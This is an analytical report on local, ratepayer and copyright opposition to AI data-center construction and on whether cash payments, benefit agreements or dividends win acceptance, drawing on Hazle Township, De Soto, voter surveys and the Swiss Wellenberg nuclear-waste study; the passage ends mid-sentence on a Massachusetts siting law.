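# Compensating local, ratepayer and copyright opposition to the AI buildout

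## The AI construction boom, its opponents and what they are offered

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. It uses more electricity than the older kind that stores files and serves websites, and it needs land, cooling and often a lot of water. Since about 2023, companies have proposed such sites all over the United States, and people have organised against them. Neighbours object to the sites themselves, and electricity customers object to the cost of powering them. Authors and other copyright owners have a separate complaint about the use of their work to train models.

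Developers and AI companies have responded with offers such as cash for households, special electricity prices and copyright settlements. Whether these offers end the opposition matters beyond the towns concerned because frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day) depends on very large computing sites. Local resistance is one of the few things that have stopped any of these sites.

### Who builds, and who has to agree

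A developer finds the land, applies for permits and arranges the power, sometimes before it has a customer. Hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, build their own and also rent from developers. Worldwide, they leased 52 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2026 and owned 39 GW, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic are largely tenants. Oracle, for instance, has gone deeply into debt to fund the Stargate campuses associated with OpenAI, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

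The company seeking approval for a data center at a public hearing is often not the AI developer that will use it, and residents may not know who that developer is. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* reports that a company called Culpeper Acquisitions asked to rezone 426 acres in Culpeper County, Virginia, for a $12 billion site whose eventual user might be Google or Meta. Local opposition can still affect AI developers. Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that moratoriums (temporary legal stops on new approvals) could delay or prevent facilities it needs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*.

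Zoning usually comes first. If the local rules already allow a data center on the land, the developer can build "by right" once officials have reviewed its site plan. If the rules don't allow one, a council or county board has to vote to rezone the land, normally after public hearings.

A data center also needs a utility connection. The power company studies whether its lines and plants can carry the load, and state regulators oversee the prices and terms. This step can take much longer than construction. IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026) estimates that a data center takes one to three years to build and new grid infrastructure takes five to 15. Even with permits, a large site typically waits more than a year for power, according to Latitude Media (2026).

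Gas turbines and diesel backup generators need air permits, usually from a state or local agency that applies the federal Clean Air Act. A site that pumps groundwater or discharges cooling water may need water permits too. Many projects also count on tax incentives, though these aren't strictly permissions. States waive sales tax on equipment, and counties reduce property tax for a set number of years. Major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota were suspended partly because lawmakers were reconsidering such breaks, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*.

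State governments can affect several of these steps. They can impose moratoriums, remove tax breaks and appoint new utility regulators, as the data vendor Cleanview points out in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. The White House can do less because local authorities make most of the permitting decisions.

### What each group of opponents can block

Neighbours oppose data centers through local control of land use. In Peculiar, Missouri, a residents' group fought a $1.5 billion proposal until the town removed data centers from its zoning ordinance in October 2024. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it a month later. Neighbours can veto a project this way, but only at one site, and the developer can try another county.

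Ratepayers, meaning anyone who pays a regulated electricity bill, may live a hundred miles from a data center. They or their advocates can contest its electricity terms before a state utility commission, and in some states they elect the commissioners. They can rarely block a data center, but they can change who pays for the power plants and lines that serve it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, cites studies whose estimates of how much data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by the end of the decade range from 6% to 29%.

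Rights-holders, such as authors, publishers and artists, can sue AI companies for copyright infringement. A court can award them damages and can in principle order a company to stop using the copies or destroy them. Rights-holders have no say over zoning or electricity supply, but their claim is against the company itself, which can't escape it by moving to another county.

One person can belong to all three groups, and people in the same group may want different things. Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* found that residents joined the same local fights for different reasons, including light pollution, greenhouse gases and existential fears about AI. A compensable grievance is an objection that some feasible payment or change of terms would remove. Noise is probably compensable, since a developer can pay for sound walls and more distance from homes. Fear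 of what the models will do probably isn't, because the developer could address it only by not building.

### The offers

| Offer | What it consists of | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Household cash | Direct payments to people near the site | Neighbours |
| Community benefits agreement | A contract that promises money or conduct to a locality or local groups in return for approval or support | Neighbours and the officials who vote on zoning |
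| Tax revenue | Property tax, or agreed payments in its place, for schools and services | Local governments, and neighbours as taxpayers |
| Design and water pledges | Lower buildings, greater distance, noise limits, cooling that reuses its water | Neighbours |
| Large-load tariff | Electricity prices and contract terms only for very large customers, often with a minimum demand charge: a charge on a fixed share of the power a customer reserved, owed whether or not it is used | Ratepayers |
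| Private power, grid payments and bill offsets | Generation on the site, money for transmission lines, credits on other customers' bills | Ratepayers |
| Class settlement | Money that ends a lawsuit for a whole group of claimants, apart from those who opt out | Rights-holders |
| Licence | Payment for permission to use works | Rights-holders |

In October 2026 President Trump urged developers to "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a 'dividend'", in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reproduces. On the ratepayers' side, Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes a contract under which Meta buys 7 GW from Entergy Louisiana. The utility itself estimates that the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

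An offer that helps one group can harm another. A data center with its own gas plant takes less power from the public grid, which should please ratepayers, but it also puts a power station next to the neighbours, and Data Center Watch expects such projects to attract additional opposition. A concession can also reduce opponents' leverage. The developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it returned with a plan that addressed the complaints by making the building smaller and moving it farther from houses. The new site was on a part of the property that needed no rezoning, so the company also avoided a rezoning vote.

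### How much the opposition has stopped

Most of the figures in circulation come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to large data centers. It publishes summaries and sells the full reports, which draw on local news, government filings, petitions and social media. A firm in that business has some interest in the risk looking large, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

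| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Stated value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 6 blocked, others delayed | $64 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | "dozens" | $152 billion or $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

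Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both totals for 2025 but does not explain why they differ. The figures for early 2026 are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and Rogelberg's article. The latest quarterly report covers April to June 2026. Data Center Watch (2026) announced it in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, and its main numbers became public through Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware.

A project counts as blocked when local authorities deny a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. It counts as delayed when opposition or regulatory trouble has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. Only the first report's summary gives separate totals, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. Later summaries combine the two, and headlines tend to drop the word "delayed", as the one in Tom's Hardware did.

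Even a project counted as "blocked" may return in similar form. Of that first $18 billion, $14 billion was a single project by the developer Tract near Phoenix, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and in August announced a similar one in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the old one still counted as blocked. One development in Prince William County, Virginia, made up $24.7 billion of the $46 billion in delayed projects. These two projects account for about 60% of the original $64 billion. Because single projects can change the totals this much, the fall from $130 billion to $68 billion between the first two quarters of 2026 is hard to interpret. Adding up quarters could also count a project more than once if it stays delayed.

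Data Center Watch itself cautions that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", in which utility capacity, regulation and the market also contribute to delays.

Other trackers get different results. Relae counted only cancellations due to community pushback and found 16, worth $64 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (the match with the older dollar figure is a coincidence). Local governments formally denied seven of them and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the year's cancellations by early October above everything Data Center Watch had listed as blocked or delayed in the first half. Yet in February the research firm Sightline had just nine cancelled projects in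 its database and described most troubled projects as late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More projects are failing, but the dollar values come from developers' announcements about buildings that might never have been built anyway. At the end of 2025, only a third of the 241 GW in the disclosed US pipeline was under active development, according to a Wood Mackenzie count reported by the American Public Power Association (2026).

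### The bargain, and the case against it

The argument for compensation rests on what economists call Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site is worth $500 million more to its builder than the next-best site, but costs each of 10,000 nearby households $20,000 in noise, lost views and lower house prices, or $200 million in all. Any payment between $20,000 and $50,000 per household would leave both sides better off than a refusal would, so the builder should offer one, the households should accept it, and the opposition should end.

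The most a developer will offer a community is the site's advantage over the alternatives, not the whole value of the data center. While other counties are willing to host it, the developer will leave rather than pay much. As more counties refuse, the alternatives get worse and the developer's offers should rise.

The conclusion depends on three conditions besides the arithmetic. Somebody has to be able to accept on behalf of everyone, or a few dozen of the 10,000 households can refuse any price and go to court. The payment has to reach the people who can block the project, because a county may welcome the tax revenue while its residents keep organising against the project. And the grievance has to be one that money can make up for.

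Some people think opponents lose even without a bargain, because demand for computing is so strong that AI companies would pay more for the remaining sites or build where they are welcome. Tighter land-use rules, they argue, would only squeeze out poorer bidders. Some market evidence supports this. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that specialist AI cloud companies in the Asia-Pacific region already pay a premium for faster delivery. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) also runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

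But a higher offer helps only if someone can accept it. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, and Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month one, both without a specific project before them. Paying more doesn't eliminate the wait for a grid connection either. A company that pays more and moves elsewhere may also lose a year or two, which slows the buildout even if the company eventually builds.

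The opposite prediction is that payment will not end the opposition, or will increase it. Some objections cannot be settled with money. Groups learn from one another, so a concession in one town may become the opening demand in the next. Officials who accept an offer may lose the next election. In Warrenton, Virginia, residents voted out every council member who had supported Amazon's proposed data center.

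Coalitions can also break up for reasons other than money. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that the present mood reminds him of the early fight over fracking (the extraction of gas from shale with high-pressure water), when many Republicans also opposed it, before it "slowly became a partisan issue". If a data-center coalition weakens after a payment, the cause may be party loyalty rather than the payment.

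Approval is the easiest outcome to observe but the least informative, because a board can approve a project even if everyone at the hearing objects. A better measure is whether opposition groups disband and drop their lawsuits once the money arrives or go on to fight the next site. Later votes show whether the wider public considers the matter settled. If the bargaining argument is right, opposition should fall by all these measures in communities that were paid, but not in those that weren't.

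Developers could build around local opposition, so it could persist in every town without limiting total computing capacity. North American customers leased a record 13.5 GW in the third quarter of 2026, according to InfoCom, the same quarter in which Relae's count of cancellations more than doubled. Some of that leased capacity hasn't been built yet. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) forecasts that the 70 GW under construction in the United States will go ahead largely as planned, but that much of another 276 GW still in planning will be late or move to remote sites, federal land or other countries. Goldman Sachs expects US data-center power demand to more than double, from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, but only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*.

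## Cash for households in Hazle Township and De Soto

The most direct test of the bargaining argument is to offer money to the people who object. In 2026, NorthPoint Development did this in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, and Digital Realty did it in De Soto, Kansas. Both offers were worth up to $10,000 per household. NorthPoint made its offer after the township had refused its project, while Digital Realty already had the planning commission's approval for its first phase.

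### Project Hazelnut

In January 2025, NorthPoint, a Missouri company that builds large industrial sites, announced Project Hazelnut, a plan for 15 data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of former strip-mining land. *Northpoint Proposes 1,280-Acre Data Center in Pennsylvania* (Raffetto, 2025) reports that work on the first five would start in late 2026 and on the last seven in 2029. The intended user turned out to be Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, according to *Pennsylvania AI Data Centre Firm Offers Eligible Households $10,000 if Project Opens* (IBTimes UK). Governor Josh Shapiro's administration put the project in a program for faster state permits.

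In November 2025 Hazle Township's three supervisors unanimously rejected the development plan in front of more than 200 residents, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025). NorthPoint went to court and meanwhile kept applying for state permits. At a state hearing in February 2026, a resident asked whether the refusal had changed the company's plans, and NorthPoint vice president Brian Stahl said no, according to WVIA's *Residents raise questions as developer describes Hazle Twp. data center plans* (2026).

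In May, NorthPoint announced a $30 million fund, partly to offset increases in residents' utility bills. Dallas Post's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community development package* quotes Stahl as saying that communities "deserve guarantees now". A Luzerne County judge later ruled against the company but left it a way to seek approval. According to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*, the judge held that the project should go to the township's zoning hearing board as a special exception, a use the board can allow if it meets set conditions.

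Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months* (2026) reports that the supervisors voted for a moratorium on June 8, less than two weeks after the ruling. The township's zoning ordinance didn't mention data centers, so the supervisors declared parts of it invalid and gave themselves 180 days to write rules.

That same month, residents began receiving letters from NorthPoint. The company offered each of the township's roughly 4,500 households $10,000 to spend on "whatever you want" if local leaders approved the project, according to PhillyVoice (2026). The median household income in Hazle is about $60,000, so the payment would equal about two months' income for a typical household.

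NorthPoint would pay only when the first of the 15 buildings receives its certificate of occupancy, the document that lets the owner start using a finished building, according to Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household*. The letter offered the money with no strings attached, so a household that had fought the project would apparently get the same check as one that had supported it. Residents can't take the money now, and they can't really accept or refuse it individually. The decision belongs to the supervisors. One of them, Anthony Griguoli, told residents in August that he didn't know whether the payments would happen, according to Știrile ProTV's *Motivul pentru care locuitorii unui oraș din SUA refuză câte 10.000*.

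News reports give different totals because NorthPoint is also offering money to the township. Households would get $45 million. Another $15 million would fund grants for things like job training and youth programs, and the township would get $105 million, at $7 million a year for 15 years, for purposes such as a police force and lower trash fees. The total is $165 million, but some reports give $120 million, which leaves out the household checks. The whole package is more than five times the size of the May fund and equals about $36,700 per household, though only 27% of it would reach households as cash.

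NorthPoint also has a tax reason to want the town's support. Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data centers from its 6% sales tax on computer equipment, and in August Shapiro tied that exemption to new standards. His spokesperson said developers who want it must have "the support of the local community". The exemption on $2.75 billion of equipment would be worth $165 million, as much as the entire package.

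The project still has no local approval. NorthPoint has appealed to the Commonwealth Court, a state appeals court, and IBTimes UK describes the outcome as unresolved. The new zoning rules may matter more than the appeal. An October draft allowed data centers only by special exception and kept them at least 1,250 feet from residential zones, according to Times Leader's *Hazle Twp. data center ordinance meeting rescheduled to Thursday*. But the version residents debated at a later special meeting would let developers build by right in one industrial district, with the distance cut to 500 feet. Many of the dozens who spoke wanted the special exception back, Times Leader's *Hazle Twp. residents debate proposed data center ordinance* reports. The township has until December 7 to adopt a final text.

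In its letter, NorthPoint put its nearest building more than 750 feet from any residential parcel. A 1,250-foot rule might therefore have forced the company to redesign the site, but a 500-foot rule probably wouldn't. The $7 million a year may have changed some minds at the township, but state law could also explain the change. Pennsylvania doesn't let a municipality exclude a lawful use everywhere within its borders, so the township has to allow data centers somewhere, whatever NorthPoint pays.

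### Why Hazle residents objected

Many residents thought $10,000 was too little. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, told the Wall Street Journal that it "doesn't match how much it's going to tank my property value". On a hypothetical $200,000 house, the payment would cover a 5% fall in price. If Fasnacht expects a bigger fall, he is right to refuse, and a larger offer might satisfy him.

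Nobody can say with much confidence whether nearby home values would fall, or by how much. The National Association of Realtors, the trade body for US estate agents, found in September 2026 that home values in counties with at least ten data centers had risen about 95% over the past decade, against 64% in counties with none. That doesn't show that data centers raise prices, because counties with many data centers also tend to have higher incomes and faster job growth. Lawrence Yun, the association's chief economist, also said that county figures "can't tell us what happens to an individual home next to a facility".

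A flat payment also gives households the same amount for very different losses. Someone who lives two miles from the site may lose almost nothing and gain $10,000, while the neighbor at the fence bears most of the noise and gets the same check. Ed Parks, who lives next to the site, accused NorthPoint of trying to "drive a wedge" between these two groups, according to TechRadar's *AI data center developers offered every house in this town $10,000*. Their unequal net gains support his point, whether or not the company intended to divide them. A payment meant to make up for losses would give the nearest households much more than the rest, but equal checks make sense if the aim is to win over a majority of the people who elect the supervisors.

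Residents called NorthPoint's offer a "bribe" at public meetings and on the opponents' Facebook page. NorthPoint made the offer openly to everyone, whereas a bribe in the ordinary sense goes secretly to an official. Mary Fox, the director of Pennsylvania's Ethics Commission, called it a creative approach of a kind she hadn't seen before. The residents seem to mean that the company wants them to drop an objection it hasn't dealt with. Ashley Bahrt, who got involved after she saw that woodland on the site had been cleared, complained that the money did nothing about the project's size or its environmental effects.

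She is only partly right. The package included promises to use no local drinking water for cooling, to conserve two acres for every acre cleared and to keep noise at the property line quieter than a household dishwasher. But NorthPoint had planned to cool the site with treated wastewater before it lost in court, and the revised plan still has 15 buildings.

Other objections had little to do with the site. Tom's Hardware's *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's interviews, lists dislike of AI and distrust of AI executives and local authorities. More money is unlikely to ease these objections. The Journal found few residents eager to trade their approval for the check, although the project does have supporters. The head of a local electrical contractor brought about a dozen employees to the zoning meeting to speak up for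 the looser draft.

### De Soto, where construction comes anyway

Digital Realty, a data center company whose clients include Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, is offering credits instead of checks. Each household in De Soto would get up to $1,000 a year for ten years toward its property tax or utility bills. The company says it will commit $20 million in total, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers Kansas town residents $1,000 each for 10 years*. That would cover 2,000 households at the full rate. At a 5% interest rate, ten yearly payments of $1,000 are worth about $7,700 today.

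Digital Realty isn't asking residents to approve anything in return for the credits. The city's planning commission approved the first phase, a two-story, 450,000-square-foot building, on September 22, before the company announced them. Site preparation has begun, and the company expects to start construction in 2027. Another developer, Beale Infrastructure, is already building a data center down the road. "I think we're stuck with what we have," Toni Caldwell, an opponent, told Ledonne, a reporter for the Kansas City television station KSHB.

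Opponents can still affect the site's expansion, which could eventually take it from 280 acres to 1,400. Caldwell and her neighbor Sara VanDeCreek helped launch a petition to put large data centers to a public vote, and it has more than 400 signatures. Kansas law requires cities to hold such votes if a petition gets enough signatures, but only on new policy ("legislative" matters). The petition fails if a court decides that it tries to override an "administrative" decision made under existing rules. If it qualifies, De Soto could vote as early as March 2027.

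"It's a bribe, is what it looks like," Caldwell said, using the same word as people in Hazle. She said she couldn't take money from a company that wouldn't answer questions about long-term effects. VanDeCreek acknowledged that many people in town could use $1,000 a year, but was suspicious of the timing. The city had scheduled a hearing for November 19 on tax-increment financing for the project, which would use the extra property tax from the development to help pay the development's costs. A resident might fairly wonder whether tax the town would otherwise have collected was helping to fund her credit.

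Neither woman dropped her opposition when Digital Realty announced the money. But the company doesn't need their consent for the first building, so construction would go ahead even if the credits persuaded no one. Any effect the credits have should show up in how many people sign the petition or vote to limit the later phases.

### Asking voters for their price

In early and mid-October 2026, Heatmap, the climate and energy news outlet, asked 2,500 registered voters nationwide whether a single cash payment would persuade them to accept a data center nearby and, if so, how large it would have to be. Holzman reports in *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* that a majority said no amount would be enough. Among those who named a sum, the median was around $10,000 and the mean was $146,000.

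The mean isn't much use because some people raised it by writing $999,999, the most the survey allowed. If everyone else had averaged $10,000, about one in seven respondents would have had to write the maximum to produce that mean.

NorthPoint offered almost exactly the median, but this is less encouraging than it looks because the median leaves out the majority who refused, and many of the people it includes may not have been opponents at all. In a Heatmap survey that WXPR's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (2026) describes, 75% of respondents opposed a data center in their community. The other 25% would presumably take money for something they didn't much mind, and they could make up half or more of those who named a price.

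The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* avoids this problem because it asked the question only of people who opposed a local data center or had no opinion. Their median price was also $10,000, and 22% required more than $1 million. This suggests that many objectors have a price a developer could afford, which is hard to reconcile with Heatmap's result. The wording may explain some of the gap. Heatmap asked about cash, while the Institute described a one-time tax rebate that the company would negotiate with local government. People may find it easier to accept a rebate negotiated by their own officials than a check from a developer.

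Both surveys asked about hypothetical money, and people might choose differently if the offer were real. Survey respondents lose nothing by refusing, so they can answer "no amount" simply to express disapproval of AI companies. Someone who would take $10,000 may also ask for more, as people do when they expect to haggle. Some of those who refused would probably accept a real check if they had a bill to pay.

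The error can also run the other way. A person may name a price for an abstract "data center" and change their mind when they see plans for 15 buildings. An actual offer may also put people off by making a civic question feel like a purchase, an effect economists call crowding out. Some real offers, including the one in Hazle, don't give households an individual choice. A resident can campaign against the project and still cash the check if it goes ahead, so even if every household took the money, that wouldn't prove they had wanted the deal.

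To test why people object, the Institute also ran a randomized experiment comparing reactions to data centers with reactions to landfills, warehouses and nuclear power plants. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but when they considered a data center they judged the AI industry as a whole. If that's right, a developer who offers money for noise and lost views addresses only part of the objection.

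### The data center dividend

Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a technology think tank, thinks the one-time payment in Heatmap's question may have hurt the result, and would prefer payments that continue "in perpetuity". His organization was among the first to promote a "data center dividend", modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which sends residents checks funded by the state's oil, gas and mineral royalties. Lyman argues that regular payments would give people, especially in rural areas, a material stake in the AI economy.

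The comparison with Alaska is imperfect because Alaska's residents share the income from resources the state owns, and they don't have to approve a particular oil well to get their checks. A data center belongs to a private company, which decides what to offer and usually wants something in return. A state could come closer to the Alaskan model by taxing data centers and paying out the proceeds to all its residents, but that would weaken the link between the payment and the people who live beside the site.

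President Trump took up the idea in speeches and then in his post of October 21. The midterm elections were two weeks away and public opposition was rising (Almazora, 2026, *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a 'dividend' for support*). Heatmap had finished or nearly finished its poll by then, so the post can't explain much of the refusal.

Trump's support may have made the dividend harder to sell afterwards. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, a political spending group allied with the Democrats, told Holzman that voters in focus groups saw the dividend as a bribe, and that Trump's support strengthened their belief that technology companies control the government. Thomas was campaigning against Trump's party, which is a reason for some caution about her account. But it fits Heatmap's poll, in which a majority of respondents thought AI companies had more control over the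 government than oil companies, drug makers or banks did.

Holzman concludes that the dividend failed politically, because the Democrats won the midterms with a campaign that attacked data centers. That conclusion seems premature, since two weeks is very little time for a proposal to change votes and hardly anyone had received a payment. The offers in Pennsylvania and Kansas don't test Lyman's idea either, since NorthPoint would pay only once and Digital Realty would stop paying after ten years.

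## The Swiss nuclear-waste survey and the effect of offering money

The best-known evidence that a payment can reduce support for an unwanted project comes from a 1993 survey in Wolfenschiessen, a village in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people there whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository under the Wellenberg, a nearby mountain. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when the economists added a yearly payment to the question.

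A year after the survey, with real money on offer, the villagers voted for the repository. Researchers cite that vote far less often than the survey result.

### The two questions

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, analyzed interviews with 305 residents about the Wellenberg, a serious candidate site for Switzerland's low- and intermediate-level waste. Interviewers asked residents to suppose that Nagra, the cooperative responsible for disposing of the country's nuclear waste, had proposed the site after test drilling, that federal experts had checked the plan, and that parliament had approved it. When asked whether they would accept the plan at a town meeting, 50.8% said they would, 44.9% said they wouldn't, and the rest didn't care where the repository went.

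The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, funded by taxpayers throughout Switzerland. Each respondent heard one of three amounts, equal to $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. If children counted, even the smallest amount would have brought a family of four $8,700 a year, not much less than the one-time payment of $10,000 that NorthPoint offered Hazle households.

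Everyone who refused the first offer then heard a higher one. The lowest sum rose to $3,263, the middle one to $6,525 and the highest to $8,700. Only one of the more than 200 people who heard a higher offer accepted it.

### How a payment could lower support

The theory behind the survey began with blood donation. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying donors undermines their sense of civic duty, so some stop giving. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow discussed his claim, but Frey and Oberholzer-Gee point out that both assumed payment adds to donors' existing altruism without reducing it. If so, paying more always brings in more blood.

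Frey's theory of crowding out drops the assumption. Suppose a resident decides how much support, S, to give a project when the payment is E. Support has a marginal benefit, b, which includes the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and a marginal cost, c, such as the expected harm from the site. The resident gives support up to the point where b equals c. If the payment changes slightly, support changes by

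dS/dE = (∂b/∂E − ∂c/∂E) / (∂c/∂S − ∂b/∂S)

The denominator is positive at any real maximum, so the sign of the numerator determines whether payment raises or lowers support. The first part of the numerator is the effect on motivation. If people take less satisfaction in a duty once somebody pays for it, ∂b/∂E is negative, which lowers support. The second part is the ordinary price effect. Money reduces the cost of support, so ∂c/∂E is negative, and subtracting it raises support. Payment reduces support whenever the loss of motivation is larger than the price effect.

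In a simplified example with invented numbers, a woman must either accept or refuse the repository. She thinks it would cost her 3,000 francs a year in worry and lost property value, but her sense of duty is worth 4,000 francs to her, so she accepts it without payment. Parliament then offers her 2,500 francs. If her sense of duty stays intact, the duty and the payment are together worth 6,500 francs to her, and she still accepts. If the offer destroys her sense of duty completely, she has only the 2,500 francs, which is less than the cost, so she refuses.

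In this version, though, she would agree again at 3,750 francs, because once her sense of duty has gone, more money can only make her more willing. The survey found almost nobody like her, so the simple model fits badly where it should fit best. Perhaps the higher offers still fell short of people's losses, or perhaps most of those who refused weren't weighing sums and thought a decision of this kind shouldn't have a price.

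Other studies suggest that payments and fines can also backfire outside nuclear policy. The economist Bolle, who cites the Swiss result, describes a field experiment in Israeli kindergartens where parents picked up their children even later after the kindergartens introduced a fine for lateness. He also mentions a review of 128 studies that found strong evidence of crowding out in several activities. That review was mostly about whether rewards reduce people's interest in tasks they enjoy, so it applies less directly to living near radioactive waste.

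### Other reasons to refuse

People may read a large payment as a warning. Villagers who had thought the repository fairly safe might have wondered why parliament would pay them thousands of francs a year to live near it. This would explain why a better offer won over almost nobody, since a larger payment would also suggest a greater risk. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked respondents about this, and few said they saw a link between the size of the payment and the size of the risk. That is decent evidence against this explanation, though people aren't always aware of what changed their minds.

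Many of those who turned the money down said they couldn't be bribed. This is similar to crowding out but not the same. A person who sees the offer as a bribe may still feel a sense of duty and refuse because of it. The difference matters in practice because suspicion of bribery should depend on who is paying and why. In the Swiss question, parliament made the offer after experts had approved the site, and taxpayers bore the cost. A developer who offers checks after losing a vote, as NorthPoint did, looks much more like someone buying a decision.

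The villagers might also have refused the first offer in the hope of a higher one. If so, many should have accepted the second offer, which was 50% higher for two of the groups and 33% higher for the third, but only one person did. Some might have refused again because their first refusal had raised the offer, but it is hard to believe that 200 people were bargaining this way in a survey that couldn't pay them anything.

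The survey's design also leaves some doubt, because the same people answered both questions in the same order and no comparison group heard the question twice without an offer of money. Some respondents may have had second thoughts because the interviewer asked again. Those who refused one sum may also have refused the next to be consistent. Offering payment to only a random half of the village would have avoided both problems.

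### What the voters did

The real offer was to the municipality rather than to individuals. In 1994 Nagra signed an agreement with the village and the canton under which Wolfenschiessen would receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years, according to the political yearbook Année Politique Suisse. The canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same. The village had roughly 2,000 inhabitants, so its share came to about 1,750 francs a head, less than the smallest sum in the survey (2,500 francs).

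The village approved the agreement in the middle of that year. But a repository also needed a mining concession from the canton, on the grounds that it might interfere with future mining. In Nidwalden, only a popular vote could grant one. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* gives the results of the village votes and the cantonal vote that overruled them.

| When | Who answered | Question | In favor |
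|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Survey of villagers | Repository, no payment mentioned | 51% |
| 1993 | Same villagers | Repository, with a yearly payment to each resident | 25% |
| 1994 | Village voters | Hosting the company that would build and run the repository | 63% |
| By June 1995 | Village voters | Change to the village's zoning plan | 70% |
| June 1995 | Cantonal voters | Mining concession for the repository | 47.5% |
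| September 2002 | Cantonal voters | Concession for a test gallery only | 42.5% |

Support for the deal in Wolfenschiessen's vote was higher than in either answer to the survey, which had pointed to a rejection. This may be because the money would go to the municipal budget rather than to individuals. A villager who would have been ashamed to take 5,000 francs for herself could vote for lower taxes or a new school without feeling bought. Her own local government had also negotiated the deal. But people had a year to think and campaign before the vote, and the voters weren't the same group as the survey's respondents, so the vote doesn't isolate the effect of the form of payment. It does make it hard to argue that offering money ruled out consent there.

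The cantonal result has a simpler explanation. The free power was worth 3.5 million francs, or about 100 francs for each of Nidwalden's roughly 36,000 people. The village would get most of the benefit per head, while the whole canton would be known as a nuclear-waste region, although most of its residents lived farther from the waste. No one measured what these voters would have said without the offer, so the "no" can't count as evidence of crowding out.

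The project had been blocked since 1995, and expert groups had spent some of that time on its technical and economic problems, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy. In January 2001 the company applied again, this time for permission to dig only an exploratory gallery, not the repository. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that people thought this had a better chance of acceptance. The village was again in favor, but the canton's "no" vote grew by five percentage points.

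Nidwalden's government then declared the site permanently off the agenda. In *Wellenberg. Ablehnung*, Marty Kälin (2002) asked the Swiss government to confirm that declaration. In February 2011, sixteen years after first refusing a repository, the canton's voters rejected one again in a non-binding ballot (Swissinfo, *Bern says yes to nuclear power plant*). Opposition had persisted through both the original offer and the company's attempt to ask for less.

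### Massachusetts makes bargaining a legal procedure

In 1980, thirteen years before the Swiss survey, Massachusetts passed a siting law based on the belief that communities would accept hazardous-waste treatment plants if the compensation was high enough. Industry needed these plants, but no town wanted one.

O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, two of whom had helped to draft the law, set out the reasoning in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (1983). They observed that proposed power plants, airports and prisons kept failing "before a shovelful of earth is turned", despite extensive studies of the sites. They thought more studies wouldn't help because the usual procedure "solves the wrong political problems". A new plant benefits a whole state, but its nuisance falls on a few neighbors, who therefore fight harder than anyone else. If the developer had to negotiate compensation with the neighbors,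 they would have a reason to agree.

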